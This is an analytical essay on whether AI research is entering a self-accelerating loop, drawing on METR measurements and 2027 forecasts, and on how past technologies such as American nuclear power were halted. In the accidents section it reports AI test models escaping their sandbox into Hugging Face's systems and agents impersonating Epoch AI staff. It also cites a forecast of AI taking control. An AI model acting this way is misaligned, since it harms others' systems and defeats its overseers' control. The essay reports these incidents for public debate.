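AI researchers would still need computers for their experiments. Suppose labour and experiments matter equally, so that research effort grows with the square root of each, and a fixed stock of chips keeps the number of experiments from rising. This halves the exponent on AI labour, so an r of 1.25 falls to 0.625. Each doubling then takes 23 per cent longer than the last, instead of 13 per cent less time.

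More efficient software could undo much of this, because it would also let the same chips run more experiments. How much it helps depends on whether small tests are informative. If a new training method's benefits appear only in a run as large as the company's biggest, researchers need a run that size to test it, however many ideas they have waiting. METR's July note lists shortages of data, of chips for training and of chips for running models among the reasons an acceleration might not last. It adds that AI could get better at research without getting better at much else. METR's researchers did not find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

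Time also limits how fast software can improve. With r at 1.25 and a first doubling that takes six months, the equation predicts that software efficiency will become infinite in less than four years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this would happen. He thinks the first obstacle would be the generation time, which is how long it takes to design, train and test a new model before it can help with the next. If that never takes less than three months, there can be at most four rounds in a year, and four finite improvements cannot add up to an infinite one.

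This rules out infinite growth but not very fast growth. Four rounds in a year that each improved efficiency tenfold would still multiply it by 10,000. Ord concludes that a strong loop normally produces growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity, and that this growth would probably end when developers could not shorten the cycle any further.

### What METR measured

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system completes half the time. METR gives people and AI systems the same tasks, mostly in software, and measures difficulty by how long people take. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models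 now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

A steady doubling time means fast, exponential growth, but in an explosion the doubling time would keep getting shorter. There are faint signs of this, since METR's earlier chart showed a doubling about every four months. But METR has changed its tasks, so the difference may come from the test.

The measure has held up fairly well under outside checks, at least as a guide to the pace. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere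 from 12 to 62.

Equal multiples of task length are not always equal steps in difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Some of the early growth in time horizons thus came easily, but this is less reason to discount recent growth, because above 30 minutes difficulty rises fairly steadily with each multiple of task length.

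The larger doubt is whether these tasks resemble research. Software tasks suit AI partly because a computer can check the answers, which makes training easy. The November report also included tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to investigate next calls for judgement too. If people must keep doing it, they will limit the speed of every project, and AI labour cannot fully replace theirs in the equation.

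### An acceleration inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is already speeding up the work of an AI company, which bears more directly on an intelligence explosion than time horizons measured in tests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, showed METR internal figures on how it trains its models and the test scores of unreleased ones, and let it interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration was due to AI.

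This is the most direct evidence so far that the loop exists, but outsiders can check little of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR added that much of it had several plausible interpretations. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the public models alone could be explained by a single large improvement, Claude Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at its old pace. He thinks only the unreleased models make that explanation untenable.

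Whether progress is "twice as fast" also depends on the scale used to measure it. The public part of the case relies on an index that merges many test scores into one number, and Ord's point about chess ratings applies to any such index. If points near the top of the scale are easier to gain than points further down, some of the acceleration the index shows will come from the scoring.

Even if the estimate is right, a doubled pace does not show that r is above 1. When AI first takes over a share of the research, effort jumps and progress speeds up, whatever r is. If r is below 1, the extra speed would then fade as the remaining ideas got harder. To tell an explosion from a temporary burst, observers would need to see whether the pace kept rising after the first jump. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent a continued rise, but Anthropic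 redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

### Naam's case against a runaway loop

The writer and futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very rapid progress, but he denies that this feedback loop can run away. He calculates from the best current data that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown.

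Naam's claim in September that there were no signs of acceleration has aged badly, since METR reported a doubled pace at Anthropic less than six weeks later. His figure for the strength of the loop is harder to dismiss, but it describes a period when people still did much of the research. The loop should get stronger if AI takes over more of the work, though METR's economists found it very hard to estimate by how much. Naam himself wrote that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

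In November, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared AI's performance on tests with its performance in real work. It used extrapolations of METR's time horizons for the tests, and figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI inside their own companies for the real work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

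A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's rate. That delay would change the date of an explosion but not whether it happens. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, which is more serious, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply. If so, improvements on tests are taking longer and longer to turn into useful research. But four months is a short record, and if staff give their AI systems harder work as the systems improve, that would also hold the figures down.

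### Forecasts for 2027

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed several prominent forecasts within days. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) concluded that Anthropic had already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

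The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during that year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI, even if those researchers were the best in the world. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 range from 35 to 65 per cent.

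They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress, with no further acceleration, put the superhuman researcher in the second half of 2027. Extrapolating staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. Their full model gave a median of February 2027 when restricted to runs that match METR's estimate for November, and a later date when the runs also had to fit a much smaller speed-up in May. The results agree fairly well, but several depend on the same estimate of Anthropic's pace and will all be wrong if that estimate is too high.

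Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was below 4 per cent in even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' own model. They concluded that the model was wrong and looked for the reasons. Such a large surprise is also some reason to doubt the new figure, especially since outsiders cannot see most of the evidence for it.

The trend in time horizons points to a date later than 2027. If the 27-hour horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, public models will be able to complete half of 2,000-hour tasks, each about a working year, by autumn 2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, expected fully automated coding to need a horizon of about a year at 80 per cent reliability, a harder standard than 50 per cent. A superhuman researcher in 2027 therefore requires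 unreleased models well ahead of the public ones, a faster trend, or automation at a shorter horizon than Kokotajlo assumed in April.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gave similar odds on 16 November. He once led work at OpenAI on making AI do what people intend, and had recently joined its board, but he was speaking for himself. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. He thought the risk of AI systems taking control from humanity in that year was nearer 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and significantly above 10 per cent if companies went ahead at full speed. These are his own judgements, and he did not derive them from a published model. Patel's forecast is less extreme. He now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to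 *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Past forecasts give some support to both sides. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. Most other people underestimated progress. Todd (2026) scored forecasts against the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that the general public and expert forecasters with strong records in geopolitics had underestimated progress the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. However, steady improvement is easier to forecast than a sudden break, and no one has a track record of forecasting intelligence explosions.

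Both November forecasts leave out a deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues assume that no substantial one takes place, and Christiano's one-in-three estimate holds only if developers do not slow down. This is the same kind of condition as Chalmers's "absent defeaters", applied to forecasts with dates. Lifland and colleagues and Christiano also want the industry to pause, so they are urging companies and governments to bring about the slowdown that their forecasts leave out.

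## When fear and regulation have stopped a technology

Governments and the public slowed or stopped several technologies before AI, though rarely through a single decision. The best-documented case is nuclear power in the United States.

### How American utilities stopped building reactors

American utilities ordered 131 reactors before 1972, 107 from 1972 to 1974, 13 from 1975 to 1978, and none from 1979 to 1982. These figures come from *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), a study for the US Energy Information Administration. By the end of 1982 the utilities had cancelled 100 of the 251 reactors, after spending about $10 billion on them.

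No American utility began building a new reactor between the late 1970s and 2013. But utilities finished many already under way, and by 1990 the United States had commissioned over 100, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*. Nuclear power still supplies about a fifth of the country's electricity.

Utilities had begun to retreat from nuclear power before a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the accident often blamed for the retreat. By the end of September 1974 they had deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*.

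The oil embargo of 1973 raised the price of electricity and slowed the economy. Utilities had expected peak demand to grow by about 7 per cent a year, which would double it in a decade. By the early 1980s, their regional forecasts ranged from 1.8 to 4.2 per cent a year. At 3 per cent, demand takes 23 years to double, so a utility could put off building a new plant for a long time.

Borrowing had also become expensive. The average yield on new A-rated utility bonds rose from 4.7 per cent in 1965 to 13.4 per cent in 1980. A dollar borrowed ten years before a plant opened would become a debt of $1.58 at the 1965 rate and $3.52 at the 1980 rate. Inflation accounts for part of that difference, but utilities had to find the money before the plant sold any electricity.

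Utilities cited lower demand as a reason for 52 of the 100 cancellations, trouble raising money for 44 and regulation for 38, but they never cited regulation alone. EIA concluded that regulation could not justify a cancellation by itself but could contribute to one by making plants slower and more expensive to build. *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor, listed similar causes, along with shortages of materials and skilled workers.

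Coal-fired plants offer a rough comparison, since weak demand and high interest rates affected them too. Between 1972 and 1982, utilities cancelled about 110,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity, but only about 23,000 megawatts of plants burning coal, oil or gas. Reactors were more vulnerable because they took longer to build and their costs were higher and harder to predict. Regulation contributed to all three problems, so the number of times utilities cited it as a reason for cancelling probably understates its effect.

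### How much regulation added to the cost

Reactors begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 or less per kilowatt of capacity, in 2010 dollars. Those begun ten years later cost nine times as much, according to *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The number of official guides on acceptable design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Many new requirements applied to half-built plants. If a new rule required a pipe to pass through a finished beam, engineers might have to redesign the whole piping system while other crews waited.

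Three Mile Island made this worse. Pielke reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that reactors under construction at the time of the accident had median costs 2.8 times those of earlier plants. He attributes the difference to design changes that regulators imposed after the accident. Some of it may have other causes, because the later plants were also finished in years of weak demand and poor labour productivity.

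*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) traces 72 per cent of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs, such as engineering services and site supervision. Changing rules create a lot of this work, but so does bad management. For the containment building, which encloses the reactor, the paper attributes about 30 per cent of the cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff interfering with the work. IFP presents this figure as the minimum that regulation added to the cost of nuclear plants. That reads too much into it, because the direct costs the paper analysed were only 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's total.

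A newer estimate puts the regulator's share lower. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) models the difference between a typical American plant of 1987 and a well-run one. It attributes 22 per cent of the extra cost and 13 per cent of the delay to the regulator, and 41 per cent of the extra cost to designers and managers. Both plants faced the regulations of the 1980s, so the model leaves out any cost or delay those regulations added to every plant. It also assumes that the regulator was to blame when builders started work with unfinished designs, which raises the regulator's share.

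I think regulation explains much of why American reactors became so expensive, while weak demand and high interest rates better explain why orders collapsed when they did. Fear contributed to the regulation. Until the 1970s, the utilities, the Atomic Energy Commission and a joint committee of Congress ran nuclear policy. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) describes how new civic groups and ambitious politicians broke up that alliance. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that pro-environmental attitudes and policies were associated with higher construction costs for nuclear but not coal plants, which suggests that local opposition mattered.

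Some of the new rules dealt with dangers that engineers had missed. Nobody had considered earthquakes in reactor design until a utility proposed a plant at Bodega Bay, near California's San Andreas fault. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger's case study for AI Impacts, leaves open whether activists set out to make nuclear power too expensive to compete or whether regulators had no reason to care if anyone built reactors.

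### Why the slowdown spread, and where it did not

Other rich countries had the same oil shock and slowdown in electricity demand, and many had anti-nuclear movements. They also reacted to accidents abroad. Italy held a referendum in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and had shut all four of its plants by 1990. Germany did not start building any reactors after 1982. Its government decided to phase out nuclear power completely after the Fukushima accident of 2011, and the last plants closed in April 2023.

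France reacted to the oil shock in the opposite way. Its government announced a huge building programme without public or parliamentary debate, and nuclear power came to supply about 70 per cent of the country's electricity. South Korea built one standard design repeatedly, and by Pielke's figures the cost per kilowatt fell by about 40 per cent, though no independent auditor has checked the Korean data. China's nuclear output has grown almost ninefold in two decades. The halt was therefore never worldwide, even after three famous accidents.

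New kinds of reactor fared worse. Heninger points out that the countries still building reactors use types developed before 1970. China's experimental molten salt reactor, for example, follows one that ran at Oak Ridge in Tennessee from 1965 to 1969. He thinks American regulation held back research everywhere because so much of the innovation had been American. Utilities' preference for proven designs may be another reason.

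The American halt now seems to be ending because demand has returned. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost about $35 billion, which gave little reason to build more. But data centers need power, and AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* says the current revival serves AI almost exclusively. The institute opposes the revival and objects that governments are using competition with China as a reason to loosen safety rules.

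### Fleets, crops and embryos

China's treasure fleets were a state project, so the state could stop them quickly. The Yongle emperor sent out the first under the admiral Zheng He in 1405, and later voyages reached East Africa. The court ended the programme after the seventh voyage, which returned in 1433. Officials had complained about the expense, and the dynasty also had to defend its northern frontier against the Mongols. The fleets never sailed again, though private merchants kept trading overseas, often illegally until the court relaxed its ban in 1567.

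Heninger estimates that this decision delayed colonialism worldwide by about 50 years, though he is unsure whether colonialism counts as a technology. Portuguese ships reached India in 1498. The halt was permanent only for the Chinese state, because other states had reasons to go to sea and Beijing had no power over them.

In Europe, public distrust of genetically modified crops led several governments to block approvals from 1998, without passing a ban. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, and approvals resumed in 2004. Cultivation remained rare, however. Since 2015 EU countries have been free to forbid it on their own territory, and most have. European farmers grow only one modified crop, a maize, mostly in Spain.

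Farmers in North and South America planted genetically modified crops on a huge scale in the same years. European livestock eat imported modified soya, so Europe kept some of the benefit of crops it gave up growing. In December 2025, negotiators for EU governments and the European Parliament agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from the strictest rules, so these restrictions are also beginning to ease after more than a quarter of a century.

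The most widespread halt is on human germline editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants inherit. Many countries forbid it, and most scientists in the field reject it for now. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited, and a court in China sent him to prison the following year. Nobody has openly repeated the experiment. Countries lose little by forbidding it, because parents who carry an inherited disease can usually avoid passing it on by having their embryos screened.

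Some pauses end quickly. Biologists agreed in 1974 to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and lifted the moratorium once they had worked out how to contain the risks. A similar safety rule would not satisfy critics of embryo editing, because many of them object to the aim as well as the danger.

### Heninger's boring future

Heninger drew a general argument from such cases in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023). He asked readers to imagine telling someone in 1978 that the United States would open no newly started nuclear plant until 2023. That person might have predicted a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state. In fact the rules for one industry tightened until building no longer paid, while the rest of the economy kept growing. (Heninger admits that the dates are slightly unfair, because one plant begun in 1973 opened in 2016.)

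He thinks people make the same mistake about AI when they assume only a catastrophe or a tyranny could stop it. His other examples include geoengineering, which opponents have mostly kept from outdoor trials, and vaccine tests that deliberately infect volunteers. These halts did not require an unusual form of government. Most of the worldwide halts have lasted about 50 years.

According to Heninger, one country's rules can have such wide effects because most new work in an industry comes from one or a few cities. If regulation breaks up such a cluster, it usually doesn't reappear abroad. Russia and China approved COVID-19 vaccines before Western countries did, but the Russian and Chinese vaccines were less effective. Copying an existing technology is much easier than inventing one, so governments find it easier to prevent an invention than to stop it spreading.

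Heninger collected cases in which people did hold back, so his argument shows that progress in one sector can be halted for a long time, but not how often such attempts succeed. One of his readers listed failures: the prohibition of alcohol, the wars on drugs and online piracy, and China's attempt to keep silk-making to itself. People can carry on all of the restricted activities in secret with modest means, which is much harder with a nuclear plant.

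Another reader pointed out that a nuclear plant takes six to eight years to build and longer to pay for itself, whereas a company can train and sell an AI system within a year. Voters and investors would therefore see much sooner what they were losing to a ban on AI. Heninger replied that most policymakers expected AI to add perhaps one percentage point to growth, a benefit comparable to those that governments had given up before. His reply was fair in 2023, but it is less convincing now that AI is speeding up research inside at least one leading company.

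### Whether a lasting ban needs a police state

Matthew Barnett argued the opposite in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. He gave a 10 to 50 per cent chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. He expected even a temporary pause to be extended, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe. But he thought sustaining such a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state.

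Barnett compared AI with tax havens. Governments broadly agree that they would collect more tax if no country undercut the others, yet havens survive because each gains from keeping its own taxes low. A country that developed advanced AI alone might gain far more than any haven does.

Falling costs would make cheating easier every year. Barnett estimated that the price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. He also cited a finding that the computing needed for a given result in image recognition halved about every nine months as methods improved. If both trends continued, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $6,000 in ten years. Inspectors can find a billion-dollar data center, but they could not search every office and home without the kind of surveillance that Barnett fears.

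Nora Belrose, whom Heninger quotes in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, worried that a global government strong enough to enforce the ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, which she considered an existential catastrophe itself. She and Barnett therefore think a ban would either fail or require measures that may be as bad as the danger it was meant to prevent.

Heninger's best reply is that the ban would slow the trends expected to undermine it. Few people would fund or study better training methods for systems that nobody could legally build or sell. If progress in methods stopped and computing still halved in price every two and a half years, the billion-dollar training run would cost about $60 million after ten years. That would be much easier to notice than a run that better methods had also made cheaper. Only a few companies can make the most advanced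 chips, so regulators could start with them. The United States also prosecutes people who operate abroad, as it did with the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried, who had moved his business to the Bahamas.

I find this reply persuasive for the first few decades. It gets weaker with time, because thousands of companies could afford $60 million, and another decade of cheaper computing would bring the figure below $4 million. It is also weak when a government cheats. Heninger acknowledges that the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons and then kept developing them.

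Barnett and Heninger disagree more about the next thousand years than about the next 50. Barnett himself cited American nuclear power as an example of rules so strict that they amount to a ban. Heninger doubts that a police state would sustain a thousand-year ban better than ordinary law would, because each generation has to persuade the next that an institution is worth keeping. The Soviet state had enormous coercive power but fell after its elite stopped believing in it. Heninger may be right, but his argument is equally a reason to doubt that any ban could last that long.

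Cheaper surveillance could undermine both arguments. One of Heninger's readers expected swarms of autonomous drones to make policing so cheap that states could enforce bans they previously could not. A government would then no longer need a huge secret police, and might not need much public consent.

Opponents of nuclear power once argued that the technology itself would lead to a police state. In 1977, the writer Jerry Mander argued that reactors require a "techno-scientific-industrial-military elite" to guard them and their waste, according to Commonweal. Reactors did not turn France into a police state. Predictions that a technology, or a ban on it, must lead to tyranny therefore deserve some suspicion. However, neither reactors nor past bans required governments to control something that people can copy like a file.

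### Thiel and the fear of fear

The investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, thinks fear of technology is more dangerous than most technologies. In an interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* in June 2025, he said that progress outside computing had slowed since about 1970. He doubted that AI would transform everything, but wanted to keep developing it because he saw little else that might end the stagnation. He feared that constant talk of existential risk would lead people to accept a world government that promised peace and safety. Thiel, a Christian, identified that government with the Antichrist.

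Apart from the theology, his case has two parts. The first is that caution spreads from one field to the next. Nuclear power provides some evidence for this. In a 1971 case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a court ruled that regulators had to examine each reactor's environmental effects and the alternatives to it. The law behind the ruling covered all kinds of major federal decisions, including those on roads and pipelines. Energy is also an input to almost everything else. *The axis of US decline*, an essay in the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes how the economy might have grown if the country had followed a 1960s plan for a thousand nuclear plants by 2000, and links opposition to those plants with today's opposition to AI.

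The second part is that a world government would leave no one outside it to continue after a halt. rwallace had the same worry about a globalised civilisation.

The nuclear halt may have been a terrible mistake, but it was confined to one sector, and its costs don't suggest general stagnation. AI Impacts estimates that replacing coal with cheap nuclear power for a fifth of American electricity would save $16 billion a year, which is about 4 per cent of what Americans spend on electricity and less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the economy. That figure excludes anything people might have invented with cheaper power. It also excludes early deaths from air pollution, which AI Impacts separately estimates at up to 20,000 a year.

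France embraced nuclear power, yet its productivity growth slowed sharply after the early 1970s, as it did in most rich countries. This is evidence against the idea that fear of nuclear power caused the slowdown Thiel describes. A broader culture of caution might still have contributed, but Thiel would need to separate its effects from those of the oil shocks and the rising difficulty of research.

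Some countries also carried on during the modern halts. China and South Korea built reactors, and farmers in the Americas grew modified crops. Only the halt on germline editing comes close to being worldwide, and it happened without a world government. If the United States alone banned AI, China would be free to continue developing it. Thiel's fear applies much more to an agreement between the two, since few other countries could train the most advanced systems without them.

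### Whether halting AI would halt progress

Heninger expects progress to continue without AI in fields such as fusion and space travel. He points out that the whole information sector, including traditional media, makes up only 5.5 per cent of the American economy. He suggests that people in the San Francisco Bay Area may overrate AI, as people in Detroit in 1950 probably overrated cars.

A sector's share of the economy is a poor guide to how much other sectors depend on it. Electricity sales are also a small share, but few factories could run without power. AI might matter even more because it can do research, and the number of human researchers may soon stop growing. In the earlier worked example, technology now improves by 1 per cent a year. With a constant research workforce, yearly growth would fall to 0.4 per cent by the end of 50 years, and the level of technology would rise by 36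 per cent over the period. If the workforce grew fast enough to keep the rate at 1 per cent, the level would rise by about 65 per cent.

In such a world, a 50-year ban on AI would remove the most promising remedy for a slowdown that had other causes. The ban would still halt only one sector, but over several centuries this could turn into stagnation if nothing else replaced the missing researchers.

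The effect of a ban also depends heavily on what it covers. The United States stopped starting construction of new reactors but kept running the ones it had. A halt to training more capable AI could likewise leave existing systems available, and scientists would keep finding new uses for them for years. A ban on using AI at all would slow progress far more, and it would be harder to enforce because people have already downloaded many openly published models.

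### What made halts last

Past halts suggest six conditions that help a halt last. The evidence comes from a few cases, and Heninger or Barnett chose most of them because someone did stop, so none of the conditions is a law.

| Condition | Evidence from past cases | What to check for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The work needs large, expensive sites | Officials can find a reactor, but bans on alcohol and drugs failed | Whether the cost of training a system of a given ability keeps falling |
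| Users have a tolerable substitute | Coal and gas replaced reactors, and embryo screening replaces most editing | Whether existing AI gives companies and armies most of what they want |
| Delay ruins the investment | Interest and changing rules made half-built reactors unaffordable | How soon spending on a new model or data center pays for itself |
| Opponents can block projects one by one | Courts, states and regulators could each delay an American reactor | How many permits a project needs, and whether it can move elsewhere |
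| No strong rival continues | Europe took to the oceans after China stopped | Whether the United States and China both stop, and can verify it |
| The next generation agrees | Scientists still uphold the norm against editing embryos | Whether AI researchers themselves come to see the work as wrong |

A halt doesn't need all six conditions. American nuclear power stayed halted for decades while France and China continued, because electricity from French reactors gave France no decisive advantage over the United States. If AI gave a rival a decisive military or economic advantage, the fifth condition would matter far more than it did for reactors. The first condition could also stop being met during a halt, because cheaper computing would gradually make AI less like nuclear power and as hard to police as online piracy.

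## Whether opposition can stop the growth of AI computing

The inventor Ray Kurzweil thought that very little could interrupt the growth of computing. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he described plotting how much computation a dollar could buy, starting with the machines that tabulated the 1890 American census. The figure had risen about a trillion-fold in a century. He saw no effect on the curve from the Great Depression, the world wars or the Cold War, and called it an "inexorable progression". Growth continued when engineers could not shrink vacuum tubes any further, because they moved to transistors and then to integrated circuits.

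A trillion-fold rise is about 40 doublings, or one every two and a half years. If a war had stopped all progress for three years, every later machine would be a little over one doubling below the earlier trend line, a gap of 3 per cent of the graph's height. Ordinary variation between machines could hide a gap that small. Kurzweil's graph is good evidence that no war or slump ended the trend, but it can't rule out delays of a few years.

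Wars are also an unusual test of the trend, because armies want computers. One of Kurzweil's own examples is the machine Alan Turing used against the German Enigma code. The trend continues only while someone pays for research and factories, power companies supply electricity, officials grant permits and customers buy the result. A world war disrupts some of this but gives governments a strong reason to pay for the rest. The graph offers little evidence about different kinds of shock, such as voters opposing a data center near them or lenders doubting that AI will ever repay its costs.

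Kurzweil measured the price of computing, but the growth of AI also depends on how much computing companies buy. *Trends in AI* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. AI chips deliver 49 per cent more performance per dollar each year, so spending must be growing by about 68 per cent a year to account for the rest (1.49 × 1.68 = 2.5). If spending stayed flat, the computing power sold each quarter would take 21 months to double instead of nine, but Kurzweil's curve would continue as before.

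Even the price trend is slower than he expected. He predicted a billion-fold improvement in the 25 years after 2009, but the current rate would produce an improvement of only about 21,000-fold in 25 years. The compute used to train the most advanced language models has grown much faster, fivefold a year since 2020, because developers use better chips, run more of them at once and train for longer.

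### Klee's accident

Trevor Klee argued in 2022 that public fear could delay advanced AI by decades. He wrote this for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who changed its view of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can, would arrive. It put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 20 per cent. Klee argued for 2 per cent, though he doubted that anyone could justify such exact figures. He objected that the fund had considered hardware and algorithms but not society.

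Klee expected companies to widely deploy less capable AI before anyone built AGI, and one of these systems to cause a widely publicized accident. He imagined a school security system that fails to unlock the doors during a shooting, and a drug cartel that uses AI to invent new forms of methamphetamine. A frightened public would then demand regulation that made a new AI model as slow and expensive to develop as a new drug or, if children died, a nuclear plant, and China would follow. His precedent was the Three Mile Island accident, although American utilities had begun canceling reactors years earlier.

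Accidents have begun to happen. In July 2026, research models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and got into some systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI disclosed this in August and stressed that it had run the test with reduced safeguards, according to *Lázadnak a mesterséges intelligencia adatközpontjai ellen* (2026), a report in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava. In October, AI agents in an outside company's safety evaluation probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

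In September the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the growth of its most advanced systems' abilities, and the head of OpenAI, Sam Altman, supported the idea of pacing development. Népszava attributes this change of tone to incidents like the one at OpenAI. It adds that Anthropic presented a powerful new model a few days after Amodei's appeal.

There has also been a public backlash, but an accident did not cause it. The largest wave of local bans on data centers came in June, before OpenAI's test, and opponents complained mainly about electricity bills, water and noise. Klee's mechanism remains largely untested, because neither incident had the kind of victims he imagined. A deadly accident could still have the effect he predicted, and opponents are now already organised.

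It is less clear that regulation would delay AGI by decades. Klee joked that every change to OpenAI's algorithms would go through three rounds of federal review at $500,000 each. Fees of that size would make no difference to Anthropic, which by Epoch AI's estimate spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. To cause such a delay, regulation would have to hold up development for years, as drug trials do, and start soon. If Lifland and colleagues are right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, a law passed after an accident in 2028 could come too late to delay AGI.

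Klee gave two reasons why China would hold back as well. Chinese protesters have stopped some nuclear projects and might do the same to AI. He thought it more likely that the government would suppress AI as a rival source of power, because its COVID lockdowns and its crackdown on technology companies showed that it would give up growth to keep control. The government might well ban AI it could not control, but it could also keep control by developing AI under state supervision.

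He similarly argued that if AI became a military technology, civilians would find it as hard to improve as artillery, and progress would slow to the pace of fighter-jet programmes. Secrecy would shut many researchers out, but a government that feared a rival's AI would have reason to keep funding research after the public had turned against it.

### What opponents have stopped

Opposition to data centers has grown quickly. *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) reports an Embold Research poll in which 71 per cent of Americans opposed building one in their area, up from 42 per cent a year earlier. Energy costs were the main reason. Researchers at four universities project that data centers will raise average electricity costs by 6 to 29 per cent by 2030, and by as much as 57 per cent in some states.

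American local governments passed 173 moratoria on data centers in June 2026, up from eight in June 2025. *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) reports more than 300 by the end of October. Another tracker that Korolov cites had counted only 127 jurisdictions in early August, so the total depends on what one counts. A moratorium also has no effect on construction in a county where nobody planned to build.

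On 14 July New York became the first state to halt the construction of large data centers, for up to a year. Governor Kathy Hochul's executive order paused their environmental permits while the state studied how to make them pay more for power or supply their own. Lawmakers in 14 other states had considered bans or delays by July, but six of the bills had failed and a governor had vetoed another, according to S&P Global.

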